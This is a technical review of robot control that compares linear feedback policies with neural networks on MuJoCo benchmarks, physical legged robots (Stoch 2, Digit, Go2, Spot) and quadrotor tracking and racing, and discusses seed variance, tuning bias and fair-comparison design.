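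Tuning makes this worse. If a researcher tries ten settings that each work on 20 per cent of seeds, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one setting succeeds on two or more of its three seeds. The researcher then reports that setting. Something similar seems to have happened with Walker2d. Mania and colleagues tuned on three fixed seeds and reported needing a respectable 24,000 episodes, but the same settings mostly failed on fresh seeds. Recht warned that tuning on three seeds may fit quirks of the random number generator.

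Results for networks also depended on the random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a network on HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different methods (p = 0.0016). They also found that three implementations of TRPO, with the same network layout, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on that task. This spread is larger than the gap between the linear policy and the network on HalfCheetah in the 2017 comparison. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several well-known codebases included a routine to search for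 the best seed.

In the late 2018 version of *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht were more cautious than in the first. They described the usual assessment of performance on these tasks as optimistic, and asked whether a fair count of training data should include all the episodes spent on tuning. By that standard, their own gain from keeping only the best search directions is partly an artefact, because it gave them one more number to tune. They recommended tuning on one set of problems and evaluating on another, with many random seeds.

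The best scores in the original paper were 6,722 on HalfCheetah, 3,909 on Hopper and 365 on Swimmer, but these are maxima over every setting and seed tried. A later replication in sb3-contrib, a library of reinforcement-learning code, used the original settings with eight seeds and got 4,398, 3,320 and 241, which suggests how much to discount the original scores.

Unreliable training matters less to someone who needs one working controller than to someone comparing methods, because failed runs waste only computer time. If 20 per cent of runs succeed, training with 14 different seeds gives a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. The engineer can keep that controller and test it thoroughly, as long as the tests don't reuse the episodes used to choose it.

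### Why a matrix was enough

Mania and colleagues argued in 2018 that these tasks never needed networks, calling linear policies "perfectly adequate" for them. This view is well supported as a claim about what a matrix can express, because high-scoring matrices exist, but it depends heavily on the range of states the robot meets. Another NIPS reviewer remarked that it may be unsurprising for a linear policy to do well in a narrow part of the state space.

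Some arithmetic supports the reviewer. The humanoid issues a command every 15 milliseconds, so a one-second stride contains about 67 commands. Its observation has 348 entries that aren't always zero, so a linear policy can match any list of commands at up to 348 moments, provided the observations at those moments are linearly independent. It could therefore copy every command a network gives during one stride. The copy might not recover if the robot strayed from that stride, but the standard episodes hardly test recovery. Researchers have since made some of these robots run with simple oscillators that use no sensor readings.

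Recht concluded that the demonstrations were easy and that conferences should stop using them to decide which papers to accept. Walker2d's motors are one reason to agree, because they are powerful enough for the robot to succeed even with clumsy control. At every step, the robot earns one point for staying up plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. A score of 11,389 over 1,000 steps therefore means an average speed of about 10.4 metres per second, the same as Usain Bolt's in his 100-metre world record.

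A more damaging explanation is that the policies exploit MuJoCo's softened contacts. Recht showed four humanoid gaits that passed 6,000 points and said none looked particularly realistic. However, odd gaits alone don't prove that the contacts are at fault. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* says researchers originally built these tasks to test a form of model-predictive control, which produced considerably better-looking walking in the same simulator. So the simulator allowed decent gaits, but the reward didn't require them. Separating the two causes would require running the same policies with different contact physics or on a physical robot, and linear policies have since walked on physical robots.

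Easy tasks are the best explanation for the evidence. They account for the linear policies' success, for how easily the simulated robots they controlled fell over, and for the walker's weaker gait when it had to start from the floor. A linear policy is still a useful baseline. If a network can't outperform one with 102 gains on an engineer's own task, the network isn't worth the extra work of verification.

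### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Even in 2018, neural networks outscored linear policies on some of the benchmarks. After 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, networks trained with soft actor-critic scored about 11,500, while linear policies trained with ARS scored 5,024. HalfCheetah gives no bonus for staying up, so nearly all of its score comes from speed. The networks also led on Ant, by about 2,500 to 2,072, but ARS led on Hopper and Walker2d.

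Networks have improved a lot since then, mainly because researchers found better ways to train them. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced SimbaV2, which limits the size of the network's weights and internal signals. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced DR.Q, which also trains the network to predict the robot's next state. The table compares the best network averages in these two papers with the linear results from 2018. It also includes PPO, an older, widely used training method for networks. A dash means that Mania and colleagues gave no figure for that budget.

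| Task | Linear, best run of any length | Linear, 1 million steps | Best network, 1 million steps | PPO network, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,909 | 3,047 | 4,054 (SimbaV2) | 3,022 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,722 | 2,345 | 17,433 (TD7) | 1,744 |
| Walker2d | 11,389 | 894 | 6,938 (SimbaV2) | 2,487 |
| Ant | 5,146 | – | 8,509 (TD7) | 1,584 |
| Humanoid | 11,600 | – | 11,239 (DR.Q) | 477 |

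On HalfCheetah, the average network is now more than two and a half times as fast as the best linear policy from any seed or setting. On the humanoid and Hopper, the best linear scores from 2018 are still level with the best network averages of 2025 and 2026, and on Walker2d the linear record is well ahead. But the linear column lists the luckiest runs, with no limit on training, so it shows what a linear policy can achieve rather than what training typically produces.

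With equal amounts of data, the networks perform clearly better on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and slightly better on Hopper. For the humanoid, a million steps is about four hours of robot time. ARS needed 142,600 episodes to reach 6,000 points, which would take about 25 days if every episode ran its full length, though many ended early in falls. Needing that much robot time hardly matters in a simulator, but it would rule out training on a physical robot.

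The best networks have also become more consistent on some tasks. In 2018, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* said high variability was likely to affect all model-free methods. Over ten seeds, DR.Q's 95 per cent confidence interval on the humanoid runs from 11,052 to 11,426, which implies that individual runs typically differ from the average by only about 300 points. On Hopper, though, DR.Q averages 2,504, and individual runs typically differ from that by more than 900 points.

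Scores from different years are hard to compare because the 2018 results come from the first version of the tasks and the recent ones from the fourth. According to a discussion on GitHub, newer releases of MuJoCo reported all contact forces as zero in two intermediate versions of Ant, so 84 of the 111 entries in the observation carried no information. The fourth version of Ant has only the other 27 entries, so the linear and neural policies in the table received different observations on this task. Papers from the same year can also disagree. For an earlier method called MR.Q, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists an average of 7,259 on the humanoid, while *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced MR.Q, gives 10,223.

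On Swimmer, many neural networks still score lower than a linear policy. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), PPO averages 54 after a million steps and the paper's own method averages 111. A linear policy trained with ARS had reached 361 with that much data in 2018. A likely cause is that most network methods use discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, and ARS doesn't. Salimans and colleagues had warned that discounting misleads the search when actions have long-lasting effects.

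The training method can matter more than the choice between a matrix and a network. PPO and DR.Q both train networks, but with the same amount of data, PPO scores 477 on the humanoid and DR.Q scores 11,239. Isolating the network's contribution requires training a matrix and a network by the same method on the same task, as Wong and colleagues did in 2024.

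## Linear feedback on physical robots

Linear policies have also made physical robots walk, but the matrix's task was easier than in the simulated benchmarks, where it turned the whole observation directly into a torque for every motor. On the physical robots, its output first went through other software, usually nonlinear, such as a program that generates a stepping motion.

### Adjusting a gait with a matrix

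*Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* (2019) described a design, later adapted by other groups, in which a learned policy adjusts the output of a *trajectory generator* at every time step. The generator is a small program that produces a repeating leg motion. It supplies the rhythm and acts as a memory, because the policy receives the generator's internal state along with the sensor readings. With this generator, a linear policy was enough, and its only sensor was the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures how the body tilts and turns. After training in simulation, the policy ran on Minitaur, a physical four-legged robot.

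In *Gait Library Synthesis for Quadruped Robots via Augmented Random Search*, Tirumala, Sagi and colleagues (2019) used a matrix less often but let it draw the whole foot path. Their robot, Stoch 2, has four legs, weighs about 4 kilograms and runs on hobby servo motors and an 80-megahertz processor, which is too slow for a large network. Twice in every gait cycle, the controller goes through these steps:

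1. It reads the 12 motor angles.
2. It multiplies them by a trained matrix with 18 rows and 12 columns. The result is 18 distances, which fix 18 points around a closed loop below the hip.
3. It joins the points with a smooth curve, a cubic spline.
4. It sends all four feet around this curve, with one diagonal pair of legs half a cycle behind the other.
5. It converts foot positions into joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics, and a PD controller at each joint follows those angles.

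Between updates, the sensors affect only the joint-level PD loops. Tirumala and colleagues used ARS, the random search method from the benchmarks, to train one matrix for each of four gaits (trotting forwards, trotting backwards, side-stepping and turning).

All four gaits ran on the physical robot, but only after a correction. Friction in the gearboxes and contact with the ground made the real joints follow their targets differently from the simulated ones, so the matrix received unfamiliar angles and drew the wrong foot paths. Tirumala and colleagues recorded the same motion on the robot and in the simulator, then fitted a linear formula, M̂s + b̄, that converts real angles s into the corresponding simulated ones. The corrected policy is

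a = M(M̂s + b̄) = (MM̂)s + Mb̄,

which is still one matrix and a constant. When somebody pushed the trotting robot or pressed down on it, the foot paths settled back into a regular cycle.

In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains*, Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues (2020) trained a matrix to control Stoch 2 on slopes, but only in simulation, leaving hardware tests to future work. Its 11 inputs are the body's roll, pitch and yaw at three successive time steps and the roll and pitch of the ground. They found the older readings essential, perhaps because the changes between readings indicate how fast the body is tilting.

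The 20 outputs are five adjustments for each leg: a step length l, a steering angle φ, and shifts x_s, y_s and z_s. Each foot follows half an ellipse. While the foot is in the air, its position in metres is

x = x_s + ½l·cos(2π(1 − τ))·cos φ

y = y_s + ½l·cos(2π(1 − τ))·sin φ

z = z_s − 0.243 + 0.06·sin(2π(1 − τ)),

where τ runs from 0.5 to 1 over the second half of the cycle. On the ground, the last term of z drops out. The shifts move the foot in direct proportion, but the step length multiplies the sine and cosine of the steering angle, so the foot's position is not a linear function of the 20 outputs. One of the input calculations is nonlinear as well, because the controller works out the slope from a cross product of foot positions.

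In simulation, the robot trotted on slopes of up to 11 degrees. On a 9-degree slope, the policy adjusted the robot's step length and steering within half a second of a 100-newton sideways push, about two and a half times the robot's weight. Training started from a matrix that Paigwar and colleagues had fitted to gait settings they had tuned by hand.

### Thirteen gains on a two-legged robot

Two-legged robots are harder to keep upright. *Learning Linear Policies for Robust Bipedal Locomotion on Terrains with Varying Slopes* (2021) applied the same approach to two of them, Rabbit and Digit, and reached slopes of 20 degrees in simulation, but its trials on the physical Digit were only preliminary. *Linear Policies are Sufficient to Realize Robust Bipedal Walking on Challenging Terrains* (Krishna, Castillo and colleagues, 2021) reported fuller hardware results later that year.

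Digit weighs 48 kilograms. The matrix takes 12 inputs, including the torso's tilt, the slope under the standing foot and velocity errors, and sets five properties of the half-ellipse that the swinging foot follows. A PD controller on the standing leg's hip keeps the torso upright, and another fixed rule keeps the swinging foot parallel to the ground. A full matrix would have 60 gains, but Krishna and colleagues let training change only 13 and fixed the others at zero.

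They did this because an unrestricted matrix had failed on the robot. Some of its trained gains made no physical sense, such as one from the torso's forward lean to the foot's sideways position, which cannot correct a forward lean. These gains had little effect in simulation, but the physical robot amplified them and the policy failed. Krishna and colleagues suspect that the gains fitted quirks of the simulator. They then chose by hand which inputs could influence which outputs. In the policy for stairs, for example, one gain links the error in forward speed to the height of the foot path. When a foot hits a step, the robot slows, the error grows, and the foot path rises.

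The restricted policies ran on Digit without retuning. The robot walked up slopes of 5 to 11 degrees, crossed steps 4 to 8 centimetres high without cameras, and recovered from sideways pushes while stepping in place. These conditions were milder than in simulation, where it climbed slopes of 25 degrees and stairs with 15-centimetre steps. The hand-chosen structure probably helped the policies transfer to hardware more than their linearity did, because the matrix that failed was also linear. Krishna and colleagues, however, credit linear policies with transferring smoothly.

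In simulation they also compared the matrix with a small neural network from earlier work on Digit. On slopes, the cost of transport, a measure of the energy needed to travel a given distance, was 0.17 with the matrix and 0.26 with the network. The network also did badly downhill. However, the network commanded joint motions, whereas the matrix adjusted foot paths. A network with the same gait generator as the matrix might have done just as well, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether linearity helped.

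### Planning with one linear model

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control*, Bishop, Alvarez-Padilla and colleagues (2025) used a linear model of the robot rather than a linear policy. Model-predictive controllers for legged robots usually recompute their linear approximation as the robot moves. Bishop and colleagues linearised the whole-body equations of motion once, around a standing pose, and used that approximation to plan every later movement.

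At each update, the computer plans 0.2 seconds ahead in steps of 0.01 seconds. It looks for commands that keep the robot close to a reference gait. The planned motion must obey the linear model, a foot on the ground must not slide, and the forces must stay within the limits of the motors and the feet's grip. These constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, so this is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly and reliably.

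Keeping the model fixed saves a lot of computing time. For the humanoid Nadia, each round of the controller's computation requires solving a system of 3,504 linear equations. Preparing the system takes 5.9 milliseconds, but with a fixed model the computer can do this once in advance, and each solution then takes 0.1 milliseconds. The controller runs 20 rounds per command, which takes about 2 milliseconds. It sends about 333 commands per second, so it has 3 milliseconds for each one. If the model changed at every step, the preparation alone would exceed that limit.

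The controller ran at about 500 hertz on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot weighing 15.7 kilograms. The reference gait only stepped in place at a goal position, but the robot walked back to the goal from all ten starting points, where it was up to 1.7 metres away and turned by up to 90 degrees. It also stepped onto a box 24 centimetres high, with some joints 60 degrees away from the pose where the model was exact.

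Nadia is a harder test because it has hydraulic actuators and each leg weighs 21 kilograms. It stepped in place for over a minute and walked forward with strides of 17 and 30 centimetres. Bishop and colleagues ran six trials of eight steps at each stride length, and the robot completed all twelve. That result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent per trial. The robot walked at only 0.17 metres per second with the longer stride, but it was truly balancing, because its centre of mass moved outside the area of the supporting foot.

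The controller on the Go2 failed under large or sustained pushes. The footfall schedule is fixed in advance, and after a hard push the quadratic program had no solution because no plan could satisfy the contact constraints. This failure is specific to the planner, since a matrix of gains always produces some command, even if it is a bad one. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding a program that changes the footfall schedule after a push.

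They also limit their claim to movements without extreme joint angles or body orientations. For more acrobatic movements, the controller can recompute the linear approximation while the robot moves. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) did this about 50 times a second, and a physical Go1, a relative of the Go2, walked on its hind legs. Between plans, a linear feedback law corrected the commands about 300 times a second. When a Unitree H1 humanoid trotted in place for eight seconds, this feedback improved tracking by 30 per cent, which they call a marginal gain. In the run without it, a safety gantry had to support the robot at one point.

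Zhang and colleagues' planner used MuJoCo's softened contacts, which Recht's criticism of the benchmarks had cast doubt on. With the default settings, the feet slipped in the planned motions and the commands were jerky. After they changed one contact setting to reduce slipping, the remaining softness caused no problems on the robots. So a soft contact model does not by itself prevent a controller from working on hardware, at least if the controller continually replans from measurements.

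### A network that writes a schedule of gains

Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, remark that earlier linear policies tended either to exploit unrealistic high-frequency leg motions, as in the benchmarks, or to need carefully designed inputs, as on Digit. They kept a linear law from state to command but let its gains change during the motion. Their policies imitate a reference motion, such as a recording of a person walking. A neural network reads the reference pose at time t, but not the robot's actual state, and outputs a gain matrix K_t and a constant k_t. The command is

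a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + â_t,

where s_t is the actual state and â_t contains the reference joint angles. The result a_t is a set of target angles for the joints' PD controllers. Xie and colleagues call the network a *Linear Policy Net*. For a fixed reference motion, its output depends only on time, so the policy is a schedule of gain matrices.

This form makes it cheap to discourage jitter. Reinforcement learning often produces policies that react violently to small changes in the state. A gain of 20, for example, turns a sensor error of 0.01 radians into a jump of 0.2 radians in the target angle. The *action Jacobian* J is the matrix of such sensitivities, ∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ, and Xie and colleagues add the sum of its squared entries to the quantity that training minimises:

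L = L_PPO + 10·‖J‖².

Here L_PPO is the usual training objective of PPO. In an ordinary network, J depends on the state, and computing it makes each round of training about 1.5 times slower. In a Linear Policy Net, J is K_t, which the network outputs anyway.

Xie and colleagues trained both kinds of policy by the same method on the same simulated humanoid, so their comparison is better controlled than most between matrices and networks. They used three seeds each for walking, a table-tennis footwork drill and a backflip. The Linear Policy Net learned fastest on all three motions. An ordinary network with the same penalty needed almost twice as many rounds, and each round was slower, so training took nearly three times as long.

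The next table shows how much of the command signal's energy lay above 10 hertz, roughly the limit of human motor control. The "change penalty", the usual remedy for jitter, reduces the reward whenever the command changes between time steps, and its weight needs tuning.

| Policy | Walking | Footwork drill | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Policy Net, Jacobian penalty | 0.9% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
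| Ordinary network, Jacobian penalty | 2.1% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary network, change penalty of 0.1 | 5.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Ordinary network, change penalty of 1 | 1.5% | 0.5% | failed to learn |
| Ordinary network, no penalty | 8.8% | 27.1% | 26.6% |

Most of the improvement over the unpenalised network comes from the penalty, since an ordinary network with the same penalty is also far smoother. The linear structure mainly makes the penalty easier to compute. On the backflip, the Linear Policy Net is rougher than the ordinary network with the same penalty. Xie and colleagues conjecture that a linear law has difficulty with the backflip and so needs faster corrections. They also point out that the penalty limits how strongly commands react to the state, and the state changes rapidly during a backflip.

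Xie and colleagues tested the controller on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, with an arm on its back. They ran the network beforehand and stored the matrices, so no neural network ran on the robot. The controller switched to the next matrix 15 times a second and computed new joint targets 30 times a second. The stepping cycle lasted 0.6 seconds, so the gait needed only nine matrices. Spot kept its pacing gait while the arm moved quickly, and with a second schedule it hopped sideways while swinging the arm as if playing table tennis. They present these runs on video but do not count successes and falls.

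The schedule also limits what the robot can do. The policy needs a reference motion, and Xie and colleagues could not yet make the robot switch freely between skills. In simulation, however, they trained one Linear Policy Net to perform a jump, a sideflip and a backflip in sequence. An ordinary network trained the same way failed at the transition between the two flips.

### Training only the last layer

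Liu, Jain and Nguyen (2025), in *RANDPOL*, used a full neural network but trained only its final layer. The hidden layers have fixed random weights, much like the random features that Rajeswaran and colleagues used on the benchmarks. Training adjusted 5,225 parameters, compared with 377,241 for a conventional network trained with PPO. Both counts include a second network that estimates future reward during training.

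In simulation, the Go2 had to follow commands for forward speed and turning. Over five runs, RANDPOL averaged a reward of 21.8 and the conventional network 31.4. RANDPOL's error in forward speed was only slightly larger (0.27 against 0.23 metres per second), but its error in turning rate was almost twice as large. It did worse even though it had collected about twice as much simulated experience, because both methods trained for 1,000 rounds and RANDPOL's rounds were longer. However, its reward varied less between runs, with a spread of 0.6 against 3.9.

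The RANDPOL controller then ran on a physical Go2 without further training. It walked on flat ground, bumpy grass and stone, and Liu and colleagues tested it with kicks and a thrown basketball. On flat ground its forward speed was off by 0.26 metres per second on average, close to the error in simulation. The trial shows that RANDPOL works on hardware, but not how it compares with the conventional network, which Liu and colleagues did not run on the robot.

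### Where the nonlinearity went

None of these experiments reproduced the benchmark result on hardware, because none used a single matrix to map sensor readings to torques. The table shows which part of each system is linear and what handles the rest.

| System | Linear part | Where the nonlinearity went | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators* | Sensor readings to gait adjustments | Gait generator | Minitaur |
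| Tirumala and colleagues | Motor angles to points on a foot path | Gait generator with splines; leg geometry; PD loops follow the result | Stoch 2 |
| Paigwar and colleagues | Body tilt and slope to foot-path settings | Slope estimate; half-ellipse gait generator; leg geometry; joint-level loops follow the result | None |
| Krishna and colleagues | Torso and slope readings to foot-path settings | Half-ellipse gait generator; contact detection; leg geometry; PD loops at joints and torso | Digit |
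| Bishop and colleagues | Model of the plant | Contact and force constraints; reference gaits planned in advance; PD loops on the Go2 | Go2, Nadia |
| Xie and colleagues | State to joint targets at each moment | Schedule of gains; reference motion; PD loops follow the result | Spot |
| Liu and colleagues | Last layer of the network | Frozen hidden layers; joint-level loops follow the result | Go2 |

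The joint-level PD loops are linear too, but the table includes them because they take over work that the benchmark matrices had to do alone. They react to a joint's error much faster than the policy does, and an engineer can analyse each loop much like the single knee, at least while the leg is in the air.

For Stoch 2 and Digit, "linear" is a fair description of the learned part but not of the whole controller. An engineer could still use the matrix to check how the gait responds to small disturbances. In Stoch 2's case, let δx be the robot's deviation from its regular gait at the start of a half-step, with left and right swapped each time so that both halves of the cycle look the same. For small deviations,

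δx_{k+1} = (A + BMC)·δx_k.

M is the trained matrix, and C selects the quantities that the sensors measure. A and B describe how changes in the state and in the foot path affect the next half-step, and a simulator can estimate them by trying small changes. If every eigenvalue of A + BMC has a magnitude below one, small disturbances die out. However, A and B combine the effects of the splines, the leg geometry and the footfalls as estimated from small changes in the simulator, so the check doesn't cover large pushes or simulator errors. Krishna and colleagues instead tested the physical Digit by plotting joint angles against joint speeds. The curves returned to a closed loop after a push, but this doesn't prove that the gait is stable.

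Bishop and colleagues' controller uses a linear model, but its command is a fixed linear function of the state only while the same constraints are active. During that time, the usual eigenvalue check applies. When a push brings a foot to the point of slipping or a motor to its limit, the gains change. Each solver iteration multiplies by fixed matrices and then clamps the results to their limits, much like a layer of a ReLU network. A proof for this controller therefore has to cover switching between linear laws, as a proof for a network does. But the engineer knows what each switch means, because every clamp corresponds to a physical constraint.

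The stored gains on Spot come closest to a linear controller in the classical sense. For a repeating gait, the engineer can linearise the robot's motion between successive commands and multiply the results together:

Φ = (A_N + B_N K_N) ··· (A₂ + B₂K₂)(A₁ + B₁K₁).

The eigenvalues of Φ show whether a small disturbance shrinks over one cycle. Spot's gains depend only on time, so a proof about larger disturbances doesn't have to cover state-dependent switching inside the controller, as a proof for an ordinary network would.

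RANDPOL lacks this advantage because its command, like that of the RBF policies on the benchmarks, is not a linear function of the robot's state. A proof about its behavior has to account for every hidden unit, whether or not the unit's weights were trained.

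## When a neural network does better

Linear feedback has been enough for some physical robots, but those successes don't show how much performance the engineers gave up by not using a neural network. Measuring that requires comparing a good network with a good simpler controller on the same task. Published comparisons are often unfair to the simpler controller because the researchers put much more work into the network.

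### A fair comparison

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, tried to remove that bias in a simulated comparison. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, had to follow a point moving along a looping path.

All four rotors push in the same direction relative to the drone's body, so the drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The usual non-learned solution is a *geometric controller*, which works in two stages. The first computes the acceleration that the rotors should supply,

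a = K_p(p* − p) + K_v(v* − v) + a* + g.

Here p and v are the drone's position and velocity, the starred quantities are the target's position, velocity and acceleration, and g is an upward term that cancels gravity. The second stage computes the tilt that points the rotors' thrust along a, then rotates the drone to that tilt. Each stage contains a PD loop much like the knee's, but the rotations between the stages make the whole controller nonlinear. The controller has only 8 gains to tune. The competing network had three layers of 256 units and set the thrust and turning moments directly.

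Kunapuli and colleagues found three advantages that earlier studies gave networks but not geometric controllers. First, training optimises a network for the score used to evaluate it, whereas engineers usually adjust a geometric controller's gains by hand until the drone flies well enough. Second, networks get better-matched training data, since engineers often tune the gains while the drone hovers and then test it on fast paths. Third, a network may receive the next few target points as inputs, while many versions of the geometric controller omit the feedforward term a*, which carries similar information.

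Their survey covered seven papers on learned controllers, three of which included no geometric controller for comparison. In the other four, the researchers optimised the network for the score but did not optimise the geometric controller's gains for it. In one of these four, they also trained only the network on moving paths and gave it more information about the path ahead than the geometric controller received.

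Kunapuli and colleagues compared the controllers on a quadrotor with a rigid arm, whose tip has to follow a path. To make the comparison fair, they had a search program choose the 8 gains using the same reward and random paths as the network's training. They also gave both controllers the next ten points of the path. The table shows the results when one of these advantages is missing.

| Controller | Reward (maximum 15) | Position error |
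|---|---|---|
| Geometric, all three advantages | 13.79 | 0.136 m |
| Geometric, gains tuned by hand | 13.49 | 0.167 m |
| Geometric, gains tuned on hovering | 13.70 | 0.153 m |
| Geometric, path ahead unknown | 11.94 | 0.318 m |
| Network, all three advantages | 13.62 | 0.117 m |
| Network, path ahead unknown | 11.56 | 0.406 m |

Knowledge of the path matters far more than the other two. If only the network had it, the network's error would be 0.117 metres and the other controller's 0.318 metres, which would make the network look nearly three times as accurate. The fastest paths require accelerations of up to 18 metres per second squared along a single axis, almost twice that of gravity. Without feedforward, the controller's first stage commands that much acceleration only after the drone has fallen behind.

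On a quadrotor without the arm, the network still did modestly better than the geometric controller under equal conditions. Its position error averaged 0.119 metres, against 0.158 for the geometric controller, and its reward was 14.2, against 13.4. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller earns a higher reward, but their results support this only for the quadrotor with an arm.

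The two controllers also fly differently in ways the averages don't show. Every trial began with the drone off its path and facing in a random direction. The network returned to the path faster but kept a small error, whereas the geometric controller returned more slowly and ended with almost no error. Longer trials would therefore have favoured the geometric controller.

Fast recovery is important in tasks like catching a ball, which Kunapuli and colleagues simulated with the arm attached to the drone. With 0.79 seconds' notice, the network caught 65 per cent of the balls and the geometric controller 30 per cent. With 1.09 seconds, the network caught all of them and the geometric controller 37 per cent, but with two seconds they were about equal. A second network, which like the geometric controller observed only the drone's centre of mass, caught 72 per cent at the shortest notice, so the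 first network's advantage probably didn't come from observing the arm's tip instead. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the geometric controller's two-stage structure limits very abrupt movements.

The network also had a serious weakness, because it depended far more than the geometric controller on a simulator that modelled the motors realistically. The first simulator treated the drone as a rigid body whose motors responded instantly. When the researchers added motor lag and thrust limits, the reward of the network trained without them fell to 2.9 out of 15, and its position error rose to 0.86 metres. It had probably learned to jump between extreme commands, which real motors can't follow. The geometric controller, tuned on the same simplified drone, still scored 12.7. Retraining on the realistic model brought the network back up to 13.1, slightly ahead of the geometric controller.

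### What one matrix of gains cannot express

The drone results compare how well two workable controllers fly. In some other tasks, no single gain matrix can work.

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving towards a post. Let d be how far ahead the post is, in metres, and let u be how sharply the robot steers away. The robot should ignore the post at 6 metres, steer hardest at 3 metres, and have stopped turning by the time it is alongside, at d = 0. (A separate term can bring it back to its course afterwards.) A linear law has the form u = kd + b. For u to be zero at both 0 and 6 metres, k and b must both be zero, so the robot drives straight into the post.

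The underlying rule is that halfway between two states, a linear law always gives the average of its commands at those states. Any task in which that average is wrong needs something nonlinear. Three ReLU units are enough here:

u = 0.2·[max(0, 6 − d) − 2·max(0, 3 − d) + max(0, −d)].

This command is zero beyond 6 metres, rises steadily to 0.6 at 3 metres, falls back to zero at the post, and stays there. But the engineer could also compute this bump with ordinary code and give it to the matrix as an extra input, much as the gait generators on Stoch 2 and Digit supplied the nonlinear part of walking. A network is attractive when nobody can write the formula, for instance because the right swerve depends on speed, load and grip together.

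A neural network doesn't remove every such difficulty. A robot avoiding a post should steer right if the post is slightly to its left, and left if the post is slightly to its right. A linear law turns the robot only slightly when the post is almost straight ahead, although that is when it most needs to turn. A ReLU network can turn sharply on both sides, but its command still changes continuously, so at some point in between the command is zero and the robot drives straight on. The usual remedy is for the controller to pick a side and remember the choice.

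Linear controllers can have memory too. A Kalman filter carries its estimate forward from step to step, and Paigwar and colleagues' matrix for Stoch 2 read the body's tilt at three successive moments. But a linear controller can't use this memory to change its own gains. Suppose the balanced pole from earlier carries an unknown load of mass m. The controller can infer m from how the pole moves, but holding the pole at a lean of θ takes a torque proportional to m times θ. A linear controller can only add a term for m to a term for θ, so a heavier load would add the same torque at every lean, even when the pole is upright. A network with memory can approximate the product, and so can an *adaptive controller*, which estimates the load by formula and rescales its gains.

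Camera images are much harder for a linear controller to use. Let Iᵢ be the brightness of pixel i, from 0 to 1, and let the steering command be u = ΣwᵢIᵢ + b. Swapping dark and light turns each Iᵢ into 1 − Iᵢ, so the commands for a picture and its negative add up to Σwᵢ + 2b, which is the same for every picture. So if the controller steers towards a dark gate on a bright wall, it steers away from a bright gate on a dark wall. Recognising a gate regardless of its brightness needs nonlinear processing, which in practice means a neural network. But the network only needs to estimate the gate's position, and any kind of controller can use that estimate.

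The averaging rule can also make it hard for a linear controller to switch between skills. A robot on its back and a robot on its feet need different commands, and the average of the two may be useless in a posture halfway between. On Stoch 2, Tirumala and colleagues stored a separate matrix for each gait. This works if somebody can write the rule for choosing between them, whereas a network can learn that rule along with the skills. A single matrix can sometimes handle more than one skill, though, because having many sensor readings gives it a lot of freedom. On the rebuilt walker benchmark, one matrix could both get up from the floor and move forward.

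### Racing: learned control against optimal control

Drone racing provides the most direct hardware comparison between learned and non-learned controllers. A racing drone flies through a series of gates as fast as it can, so any weakness in its controller slows it down or makes it crash. The non-learned controller here is model-predictive control, a much stronger baseline than a linear controller's matrix of gains.

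Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three controllers on the same track. In *trajectory tracking*, a computer spends hours working out the fastest possible flight, and MPC then tries to keep the drone at the planned place at each moment. In *contouring control*, MPC follows a path but chooses the speed itself. The third controller was a network with two hidden layers, trained with a reward for each step k,

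r = ‖g − p_{k−1}‖ − ‖g − p_k‖ − 0.01‖ω‖,

where g is the centre of the next gate, p the drone's position and ω its rate of rotation. So the network earned points for every metre it gained on the next gate, plus 10 for finishing and minus 10 for a collision. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful runs.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
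| Simulator with the simple drone model used in design | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Simulator with realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The network was the most reliable of the three, both with the simple model and on the physical drone. It was the slowest with the simple model but the fastest on the drone.

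The zero for trajectory tracking comes from a plan that used the motors' full thrust, and the drone crashed immediately after launch. In earlier work with a lower thrust limit, the same method completed every run, at 6.12 seconds a lap. Contouring control, which an expert had tuned by hand for reliability, took 5.8 seconds a lap. The network's laps were therefore about 8 to 13 per cent faster than those of cautious optimal control, but the network failed in 15 per cent of its runs.

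Song and colleagues then tested why the network did better. They trained a network to follow the precomputed trajectory, the same objective as MPC, and MPC followed the trajectory more closely. Under realistic aerodynamics, both performed badly. They then used the same method to train two networks, one to follow the trajectory and one to make progress towards the gates. With realistic aerodynamics, the first failed and the second passed every gate. Neither was trained on randomly varied drones, so the difference came from the objective.

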